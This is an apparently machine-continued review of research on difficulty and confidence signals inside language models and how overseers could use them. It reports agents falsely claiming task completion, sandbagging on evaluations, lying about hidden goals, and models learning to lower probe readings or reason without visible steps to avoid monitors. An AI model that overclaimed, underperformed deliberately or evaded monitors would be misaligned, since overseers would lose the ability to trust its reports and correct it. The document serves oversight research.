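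In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models to navigate a maze designed to have no positive or negative associations. They extracted one direction from rewarded paths and another from punished paths. The punishment direction favored words for failure and impossibility, and it aligned with directions for negative emotions. Steering with it caused uncertainty, refusals and excessive backtracking on unrelated tasks. The reward direction had the opposite effects and pointed almost exactly the other way.

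Han and colleagues found the same effects in models that had never been trained on the maze. They conclude that training drew on an existing representation of how well things are going relative to the model's goals, which they call functional welfare. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

### One signal or several

These directions have similar descriptions, so they might be expected to point the same way. Researchers compare directions with cosine similarity:

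cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 for identical directions, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for those at right angles. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in Qwen3.6-27B and found that its cosine similarity with task badness was 0.00. A third direction, which other researchers had built from models' ratings of themselves, had a similarity of −0.06.

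Task badness and the value axis also did poorly on each other's tests. The value axis separated stories of tasks going well from stories of tasks going badly with an AUROC of only 0.46, and task badness scored 0.48 on the guessing game. This may be because they measure different things. The value axis compares moments just before and after a player satisfies a known rule, while task badness compares whole stories of progress with whole stories of repeated failure. The rebuilt axis may also have been a poor copy, since it scored only 0.71 on its own test.

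Two directions can carry related information even when their cosine is near zero. The self-rating direction separated the stories with an AUROC of 0.78 despite being almost at right angles to task badness. If the two kinds of story differed by 1 unit along task badness, that would produce a difference of only 0.06 units along a direction with a cosine of 0.06. But this would be enough for an AUROC of 0.78 if stories of the same kind varied by just 0.055 units along that direction.

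Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the task-badness direction into a mood part, which directions for 53 emotions could reproduce, and a task part, which is the remainder. The mood part made up 34% of the direction's squared length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 53 random directions would reproduce only about 1%, so the overlap with emotion is substantial, even though the instructions had banned emotional content from the stories.

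| Part of task badness | AUROC of its rise before cheating | Cheating after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.80 | 33% |
| Task | 0.75 | 70% |
| Both together | 0.77 | 39% |

The mood part seems to matter more for cheating, but the comparison favors it. The researchers scaled each part up to the length of the whole direction before steering. As a result, the mood part alone pushed the model about 1.7 times as far along mood as the whole direction did, while the task part pushed it only 1.2 times as far along its own direction. The labels are also imperfect. Stories about desperate people probably include many failed plans, so the mood part may contain some information about the task. The task part is whatever was left over, although its similarity of 0.57 to a separate task-impossibility direction suggests that much of it does concern the task.

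The word "mood" is itself open to dispute. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the directions in Claude change its output but don't reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. Negative states also don't all reduce to a single one. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) used descriptions of pain, including repeated failure, to extract a direction in 25 models. Part of it remained after they removed what it shared with fear and general negativity.

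The experiments by Jhaveri and colleagues also support tracking several related signals instead of one. Repeated rejection moved all their measures toward distress, but which situation scored worst depended on the measure. The "frustration" direction barely responded to impossible puzzles, although the model's replies sounded highly frustrated. The "desperation" direction responded most when a user described a personal crisis and nobody had rejected the model's work. A high reading along that direction could therefore reflect the user's troubles instead of an unsolved task.

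## Whether a model acts on the signal it carries

Language models use some of the information they carry about their chances of success. For example, steering a confidence signal greatly changes how often a model declines to answer. But models often fail to fix errors they have detected, and they do not reliably report changes in their internal states.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring matters to the solver only if it leads to control. Researchers have tested for control by changing the signal to see whether the model reasons better, and by letting the model choose whether to answer. They have also asked models about their internal states. These tests can give different results, since a model may be right to decline a question but unable to improve its answer.

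### Changing the signal

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues had nine models solve mathematics problems step by step. They trained a probe on the last hidden state of each solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC on 200 new problems was about 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five answers and 0.67 for stated confidence. Average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a farmer's cows give 260 liters of milk a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe estimated a 93% chance of error.

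Results varied across the other models. On new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B. The highest score, 0.98, came from a 72-billion-parameter model that solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model. A larger model is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, and solutions were limited to 512 or 1,024 tokens, so the probe may have partly detected solutions that were cut off before reaching an answer.

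To control for difficulty, the researchers generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2).

| Model | Problems with mixed results | d | Approximate AUROC |
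|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

These estimates are rough because they come from so few problems. They suggest a modest signal in three of the models and give no good evidence of one in the other two.

Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways to turn the signal into better answers.

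| Intervention | Accuracy without and with it, 3B | Accuracy without and with it, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steer away from the "error" direction | 53%, then 47–56% | 60%, then 60–64% |
| Choose among 12 solutions by probe instead of at random | 56%, then 62% | 72%, then 70% |
| Retry, and let the probe pick the better of two solutions | 60%, then 60% | 70%, then 70% |
| Blend in hidden states from a right solution, half and half | 65%, then 0% | 33%, then 7% |

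Using the probe to choose among 12 solutions failed, even though at least one was right on about 90% of problems and a majority vote reached 75% accuracy for both models. We would expect this failure if the probe mostly measures the problem's difficulty, because it would give all 12 solutions nearly the same score and its choice would be close to random. A real signal about each attempt should have helped. If a model solves a problem half the time and the probe has a d of 0.6, picking the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 would give a right answer about 73% of the time. The 7B model had a d of 0.63, yet the probe chose no better than chance, so the estimate of d, which came from 13 problems, was probably too high.

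The results of the retry experiment reflect the models' limitations more than the signal's. Even when the researchers requested a retry only for wrong solutions, accuracy rose by just one percentage point, so perfect error detection would have made almost no difference.

The other two experiments are weak evidence that the signal has no causal role. The steering direction came from the probe's weights, and the direction that best separates right from wrong solutions need not be one the model uses. The studies in which steering clearly changed behavior mostly used differences between average hidden states instead. Blending two solutions' hidden states also mixes everything else they contain, which could have caused the incoherent output. Subtracting only the error direction, a narrower change, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These figures fit a set of 15 problems, in which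 case the model solved only two more.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but their results show only that none of the interventions they tested reliably improved accuracy. They did not test whether the signal affects when the model expresses uncertainty, checks its work or declines to answer, so it could still influence those behaviours.

### Noticing an error and fixing it

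An experiment reported by Kumaran and colleagues shows more clearly that a model can detect an error without correcting it. Gemma 3 27B checked its own trivia answers and accepted 68% of the wrong ones. When asked to answer again, it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had accepted. In both groups, only about a third of the changes produced a right answer. Out of every 100 wrong answers, then, the model flagged 32, changed about 49 and corrected about 16.

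The internal signal did affect the model's verdicts. When the researchers removed the information about the answer, error detection almost disappeared, and restoring the original hidden state just after the answer brought back about 74% of it. It is less clear whether the signal caused the new answers, because the model wrote its verdict first, and writing "no" may have prompted the change.

Models that detect errors well do not always correct them well. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that an older Claude model detected only 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, but both corrected errors at a higher rate than a stronger DeepSeek model did.

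*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) tested whether it helps a model to ask a question midway through a problem. The model paused its reasoning and wrote a question, usually for another copy of itself to answer, and then rewrote the uncertain step. Before any answer arrived, a probe estimated the chance of success from the hidden states before and after the question. In the most selective version, the researchers intervened only when a separate scoring model had marked a step as weak and the probe's lowest estimate across several possible questions was at most 60%.

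This method selected 539 cases, and the model had been getting 51.4% of them wrong. The net gain was only 0.2 percentage points. Averaged over the reported groups, accuracy rose by about 7.4 points where the model had been wrong and fell by about 7.4 points where it had been right. Regression to the mean may explain part of both changes. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting five attempts in a row right, and its next five will then tend to be worse even without an intervention. Still, the intervention shows no sign of helping overall. The answers may have contained little new information, since in most experiments they came from the same model.

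### Letting the model decline

A signal that cannot improve an answer may still help a model decide whether to give one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice factual questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty did.

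But GPT-4o used this information poorly. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting correct answers. If it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident, it would have been right about 94% of the time, assuming the probabilities followed bell curves. The instructions may have interfered, because they included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

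The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B. Moving from the strongest low-confidence steering to the strongest high-confidence steering cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, but it didn't improve the model's answers. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Over all the questions, right answers rose from 20% to 50% and wrong answers from 14% to 43%.

The steering direction may represent readiness to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers built it by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which it preferred one only slightly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a different direction, the part of stated confidence that is independent of token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 31B toward low confidence along this direction also increased abstention. As the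 title suggests, such a signal can influence whether a model commits to an answer without reliably indicating whether the answer is right.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Christopher Ackerman, 2025) adapts tests in which animals can skip a difficult trial. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees how often a teammate answers correctly. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, trying to maximize the team's score. The model is never asked to rate its confidence, so it cannot succeed just by sounding appropriately unsure.

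Many of the 17 models, released in 2024 and 2025, were more likely to delegate questions they had previously got wrong, even after controls for question features such as topic and length. The effect was small, with partial correlations of at most 0.3. If a model answered half the questions correctly and delegated half, a correlation of 0.3 would mean delegating 65% of the questions it would get wrong and 35% of those it would get right. Delegation correlated more strongly with the uncertainty in the models' token probabilities, with correlations of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

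The models often relied on how the question looked instead, which sometimes misled them. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they answered those more accurately than average. Some were also reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who was always right. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

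Christopher Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether models can anticipate their own answers. A model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and to choose a different one. Several models changed their answers more often in this condition than when told that their first answer had been lost. The best model achieved only about half the increase that perfect self-prediction would allow.

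### Adding rules from outside

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their confidence before and after each problem. The ratings predicted success, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when they were less confident. This is only indirect evidence that they did not use the signal, since longer reasoning does not always help. If models do use their confidence poorly, an external program can use it for them.

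The researchers then built a harness, a program that controls how a model works. A small classifier, trained on 100 separate problems, uses both ratings to decide whether to accept an attempt or ask for another. For each new attempt, the model receives the earlier answers, ratings and reasons for doubt, but not the earlier reasoning, because that might lead it into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate step chooses among them without access to the ratings.

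The harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 questions, using an average of 2.4 attempts. Always making four attempts and combining them gave 53.7% and cost nearly twice as much. Most of the improvement came on problems the model had rated as uncertain. Accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on problems where the model had high confidence.

A more direct test of the ratings' value compared the harness with retrying equally often but at random. On 100 questions, the harness scored 47.0% and random retries scored 45.7%. The 95% interval for the harness ran from 37% to 57%, so it is unclear whether timing retries by confidence helped. The extra attempts, the feedback and the final selection could explain much of the gain on the full set.

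The ratings were also nearly useless for choosing among attempts at the same problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, their typical standard deviation was 0.048 within a problem and 0.270 across problems. Picking the attempt with the highest rating gave 44% accuracy, the same as making a single attempt. The experiment with 12 solutions showed the same weakness, but here it appears in the model's own ratings. The approach may also not work for every model, since only Sonnet 4.6, of the nine models, had ratings that met all the researchers' standards for calibration and resolution.

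### Asking the model about its state

Stated confidence draws partly on an evaluation that the model stores just after its answer, so self-reports can contain internal information. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models can report their internal states more generally by adding known concepts to the hidden states of Claude models. Lindsey told each model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials. The publicly released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

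The model often reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. The same injections did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Even so, Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the injection.

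Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could correctly report an injected thought by detecting anything unusual. They reproduced the basic detection result in two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, then added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Both models often reported an injected thought in these trials, although nobody had changed their hidden states. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and no change, they could not reliably tell the first two apart.

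*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does not simply translate it into words. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that detection and identification rely on largely separate mechanisms, and that the ability to detect injections emerges during post-training. Detection alone would still give an overseer a useful general alarm, but it would not reveal what had gone wrong.

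Smaller models show a wider gap between the signals they carry and what they report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered parts of the computation in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were almost exactly at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007. Yet a probe detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models where it was tested. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so the task was possible. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but was less confident in it after a real change (AUROC 0.647).

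Two other studies suggest that a model can fail to report a signal it carries. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behavior and remained readable where the answer formed, but almost none of the prompts produced more reports of it than matched controls did. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), steering an image-and-text model toward answering "yes" led it to correctly report injected concepts that it had otherwise left out.

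None of these experiments tested whether a model can report that a problem is hard or still unsolved. Injected concepts may be easier to notice than a natural difficulty signal because they do not fit the text. However, models may have had more training in expressing doubt about their answers than in reporting injected concepts.

### Comparing models with people

People's doubts about the 10-cent answer suggest that they also register errors they do not correct. Logan and Crump's typists slowed down after errors they did not report. Qwen2.5-7B was less confident after a change it never reported, which looks similar because in both cases information affected one response but not another.

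However, people and models can leave errors uncorrected for different reasons. A skilled typist who hits the wrong key still knows how to spell the word, but a model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may be unable to solve it. The tiny gain from retrying only the wrong solutions suggests that the models Yuan and colleagues tested often couldn't solve the problems they got wrong. These models also had a chance to revise their answers, unlike the people in the feeling-of-error experiments.

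The typists gave wrong reports because of what they saw on the screen, but Lindsey could make Claude give wrong reports without changing any text. When he forced an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's output, its answers usually described the word as an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier hidden states, its answers more often described the word as intended, and sometimes included an invented reason for it.

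The evidence for detection also differs between typists and models. A typist who slows down after an error is already behaving differently because of it, but a probe's reading alone cannot show such a change in a model.

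## Using difficulty signals in oversight

Overseers could use difficulty signals to decide which cases a person should check, whether a model should try again, which claims of success to question and which failures to investigate. The evidence is strongest for the first use and weakest for the last. When a detector looks for something rare, most of its alarms are false even if it is fairly accurate, so an alarm is usually a reason to look closer rather than to act.

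| Decision | What the overseer needs to know | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Send a case to a person | Is the result likely to be wrong? | Difficulty signal |
| Allow more attempts | Would another attempt succeed? | Estimated success rate of further attempts |
| Question a claim of completion | Is the goal still unmet? | Unresolved-state signal |
| Investigate a failure | Could the model have solved this? | Low difficulty reading with a wrong answer |

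### Sending a case to a person

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute includes ordinary mistakes among the things overseers may need to detect. People can check only a small share of what agents produce, so they need to rank cases by how likely each is to be wrong. A hard problem and a bad attempt are both good reasons for a review, so it matters little for this purpose which one a probe detects. Probes that cannot distinguish between two attempts at the same problem may therefore still be useful here, as they are for choosing which model should handle a problem.

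It is less clear how much probes add to simpler methods, since a classifier that reads the model's written reasoning can nearly match a probe's AUROC. Researchers have also mostly scored probes against known answers. A more practical test would give reviewers a fixed amount of time and compare how many errors they find when their cases are selected by a probe, by a text classifier or at random.

Ranking by difficulty would also send few easy tasks to reviewers, even though some agents falsely claim success more often on easy tasks. To help catch these false claims, overseers could reserve some of the reviewers' time for runs picked at random.

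### Allowing more attempts

Retrying every failure would waste a lot of computation, since many failures are on problems the model has almost no chance of solving. A probe that only predicts whether an answer is right does not identify these problems.

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a classifier that uses one failed attempt to predict whether the problem was beyond the model or the attempt went wrong partway. Its input comes from a transcoder, which re-expresses part of a layer's computation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The classifier's AUROC was higher than that of the best baseline without internal information, by 0.055 for the larger of their two models and 0.049 for the smaller one. Only the first gain passed the researchers' margin of 0.05, but the two gains are practically the same, and both are small.

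An overseer could use this classifier only after learning from another source that the attempt had failed. The researchers also did not train it to recognize near misses, the failures for which another attempt is most likely to help.

Some agents keep acting after they have reached their goal. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in simulated environments and have to report when they finish. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 runs but failed to close the task properly in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead. If an internal difficulty signal fell when the model met the goal, an overseer could use it to end such runs. The study measured only behavior, so it does not show whether the model has such a signal.

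### Questioning a claim of completion

An agent's statement that it has finished can be almost uninformative. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered the environment while agents worked on web tasks. Four of the six agents that read pages as text said they had finished in 99% to 100% of the altered runs, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

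Systems also differ in how often their claims are wrong. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three systems each made 75 attempts at controlling a robot. The system using OpenAI's Astra model was wrong in 3 of its 57 claims of success (5%). The two using Anthropic's Opus models were wrong in 13 of 49 and 11 of 41 (about 27% each). According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic now scores false completion claims in its reports on the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists overclaiming among the misaligned behaviors of GPT-5.6.

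An unresolved-state signal could help explain why an agent falsely reports success. *Done, But Not Sure* notes that an agent that reports success without having made any progress may have misjudged the situation or may simply use the report as a default way to end the run. Behavior alone does not distinguish these cases, and neither do hidden tests, which show whether the code works but, as *DecepEval* points out, not whether the agent was aware of a defect. If an internal reading indicated that the goal was unmet while the agent wrote that it was done, that would be evidence that the information was available to the agent.

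There is little direct evidence that probes can catch false completion claims. *Truthgate* (2026) planned to look for such a signal in a 4-billion-parameter model working on impossible coding tasks, but the model never hid a failure in 36 runs, so there were no examples to study. The true rate of hidden failures could have been as high as about 8%. Silva and colleagues' probes predicted something related, whether a program currently passed its tests, but the researchers did not test whether the agent's report was honest. A difficulty signal that falls after the model cheats successfully could also miss the false claims that matter most.

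A useful probe would have to beat a simple text classifier. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that classifiers based on word frequencies and other simple features reliably detected false success within each benchmark. It also found that language models acting as judges tended to take confident closing messages as evidence that the task was complete, so a second model that reads only the final report may repeat the agent's mistake.

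Some false claims may leave no internal sign. In one of the altered web tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and declared the task finished without checking the order. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. An overseer can catch such errors by checking the order status or the pull request directly.

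### How many alarms are real

Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs and make a false claim of success in 200 of them. A detector catches 80% of the false claims and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other runs. It flags 160 false claims and 490 honest runs, so only 160 of its 650 alarms are real, about one in four. In general,

share of alarms that are real = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

where s is the share of false claims that the detector catches, f is its false alarm rate and π is the share of runs that contain a false claim.

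A second check can raise this share. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 144 real alarms and 49 false ones, so about three in four are real. However, the two checks together miss 56 false claims, while the first check alone misses 40.

Confirming alarms with a second check works only if that check makes different mistakes from the first. If both respond to hard problems, the second might confirm half of the first one's false alarms, and only 37% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

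The agent's own tests are a particularly weak second check. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to software in stages. Their own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of the stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' tests were failing or missing in about 30% of the failed stages and 23% of the successful ones. The last row of the table applies these rates to the 650 alarms, keeping only those where the agent's tests did not pass.

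| Second check | Alarms left | Real alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 650 | 160 | 25% |
| Accurate, with different mistakes | 193 | 144 | 75% |
| Accurate, but with shared mistakes | 389 | 144 | 37% |
| The agent's own tests | 159 | 47 | 30% |

The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how common false claims are. The two Opus systems in *CodeActionBench* made false claims in about 15% to 17% of all attempts. At 15%, the original detector without a second check would flag 1,625 of 10,000 runs, and 1,200 of those (74%) would be real.

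OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors the agents it runs internally. Probes on the model's internal activity come first, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. This order makes sense because a probe takes little compute to run on everything, while people can examine only a few cases. The system looks for misaligned behavior rather than difficulty, but the same arrangement would suit a difficulty signal.

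### A failure on a problem that looks easy

When a model fails a problem that its internal signals indicate is easy, it may be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging could mislead developers, who use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which precautions a model needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that training can also cause underperformance by accident, for example when an attempt to remove a dangerous ability fails. Finding a hidden ability therefore would not prove that the model intended to hide it.

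A single surprising failure is weak evidence that a model isn't doing its best. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each of 1,000 easy problems, it will fail about 50 of them even when it is doing its best. An unusually high number of failures is better evidence. On 100 such problems, an overseer would expect about 5 failures, and 20 would be very unlikely by chance. But 20 failures could also mean that the problems are harder than they look, as pronounceable anagrams are for people.

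The probe's training data can also hide the pattern. If researchers train a probe on the results of a model that is holding back on certain problems, the probe will learn to treat those problems as hard. Labels from people or from other models would avoid this. Another model's hidden states predicted a model's success in mathematics about as well as the model's own hidden states did, so an overseer could use a comparable model to estimate how often the suspect model should succeed.

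Studies of sandbagging have mostly looked for other signs. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrowed a test from forensic neuropsychology. Someone who guesses on 100 two-option questions should get about 50 right. A person who gets only 35 right probably knows some of the answers and is avoiding them, since guessing produces a score that low about 0.2% of the time. But when researchers told small models to underperform, the models favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the test did not detect the underperformance.

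*Telling FIBS* (2026) asked models about hidden goals and used probes to detect false denials. The probes did worst on a model trained to underperform on mathematics questions in English, flagging only 5% of its lies and 2% of honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.63. If 200 of 10,000 answers were lies, the probes would flag 10 lies and 196 honest answers at these rates.

When the researchers first showed the model an example of its own underperformance, to make it believe that it had the hidden goal, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This suggests that the model carries a detectable signal in some contexts, but an overseer with such an example would already have good reason to suspect the model.

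These probes test for lies about a goal, so they don't show whether a difficulty signal could reveal sandbagging. Deception probes also vary in performance between models and generalize poorly to new types of deception, according to evidence cited in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

### Fixed thresholds and changes within a run

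An overseer can set an alarm to go off when a reading passes a fixed level or when it rises by a set amount within a run. The results for task badness in Qwen favor the second approach for detecting cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also report that in a typical cheating run, the reading at the time of the cheat was higher than in 95% of earlier turns. However, any steadily rising reading is near its highest point at the end of a run, so this figure is weaker evidence than it may seem.

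A live monitor also has to check for a rise at every turn, so it has many chances to give a false alarm. If each turn of an honest run had an independent 1% chance of triggering one, a run of 50 turns would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Readings from neighboring turns are usually similar, so the real figure would probably be lower. An overseer should therefore measure false alarms per run as well as per turn.

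Measuring a rise requires enough earlier turns for comparison, and Gemma cheated too early in the business assignment to provide them. A fixed threshold would at least have flagged GPT-OSS's cheating runs, where the readings were high throughout. The two rules can be used together, with the level identifying runs that are going badly and the rise identifying when something changed. A sudden fall is also worth checking, since it can follow a cheat.

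### Retesting after updates and on new tasks

A probe is fitted to the hidden states of a particular model. An update can change those states, so the probe may no longer measure the same thing. Across models, task badness was easiest to read at layer 51 in Qwen, layer 40 in Gemma and layer 16 in GPT-OSS, and in GPT-OSS the probe worked only at the start of each turn. Two versions of the same model would probably differ less, but an overseer cannot assume that a threshold set before an update will still work afterward.

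Small changes in a task can also change how often agents make the claims a monitor is meant to detect. In *Truthgate*, the model reported failure in all 12 runs that instructed it to admit when the tests could not pass. Without that instruction, and with added pressure in half of the runs, it declared the task done in 4 of 12, although it disclosed the problem each time. The share of a monitor's alarms that are real would therefore differ between the two sets of instructions, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

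Retesting a detector requires checking many runs when false claims are rare. If a detector catches 40 of 50 known false claims, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate still runs from about 69% to 91%. With one false claim in every 50 runs, finding 50 would mean checking about 2,500 runs by hand. Researchers can create false claims with less work, but a detector that catches those may do worse on naturally occurring ones.

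The test set also has to include runs the detector did not flag, because otherwise reviewers would not see the detector's misses. In the example with 10,000 runs, the detector misses 40 false claims among 9,350 unflagged runs. Someone checking those runs at random would find only about one false claim in every 234.

### Training against the monitor

A developer might penalize a model during training whenever a probe predicts failure. The model could reduce the penalty by failing less often, as the developer intends. It could also learn hidden states that lower the probe's reading while still failing just as often.

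For a linear probe, the second change can be small. To lower the reading from 90% to 10%, w·h + b has to fall by about 4.4, which only takes a shift of 4.4/‖w‖ in the hidden state, directly against w. The shift changes nothing orthogonal to w, so the model could still carry information about the failure that the probe no longer detects. The penalty does not distinguish between the two changes, and on hard problems the shift may be much easier to learn.

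The pressure can also be indirect. A developer who discards every model version that triggers many alarms will tend to keep versions that trigger few, whether they fail less or just give lower readings.

The closest evidence comes from written reasoning, which developers also monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) warned that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Neither paper shows how quickly training against a probe would destroy its signal, or whether it always would.

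Developers can reduce the risk by using the probe only to monitor the model, not to train it. They can also keep a second probe that they don't use to choose between model versions, and compare both probes' readings with the results of hidden tests. If the first probe raises fewer alarms but the hidden tests still reveal as many false claims, that probe has probably lost its signal.

### When written reasoning carries the work

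Internal monitors matter most when the written reasoning leaves out information an overseer needs. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested when a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took correct multi-step answers from Gemma-2-9B, put an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. They counted the error as having spread if the final answer became wrong.

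| Question set | Model's normal accuracy | Errors that spread |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted errors were changed numbers or operations in mathematics and misleading statements elsewhere, so the table alone cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of error type. When Jia and Mu planted misleading statements in grade-school mathematics, only 6.5% of the errors spread. In a harder arithmetic task, changed numbers spread 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore mattered even when the kind of error stayed the same.

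The kind of error seems to have mattered too. For misleading statements, the rate in the same arithmetic task was at most about 24%. The overall pattern also appeared in a Llama model, but it was weaker in a model trained specifically for reasoning, where fewer errors spread.

Jia and Mu's results suggest that a model depends more on its written steps when a task is hard for it. The paper also concludes that written reasoning carries no signal for a monitor on easy tasks, because the model does not use it. The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. A model that recovers from an error planted in one of its steps can do without that step, but the step it originally wrote may still have accurately recorded how it reached the answer.

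A more capable model may need to write less on the same task. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the students up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's study found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text.

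In UK AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues cite work in which probes of a model's internal activity, trained on examples of cheating, caught cases that monitors of the written reasoning had missed. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more priority to monitoring thinking that models do not write down. Some of Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider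 these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
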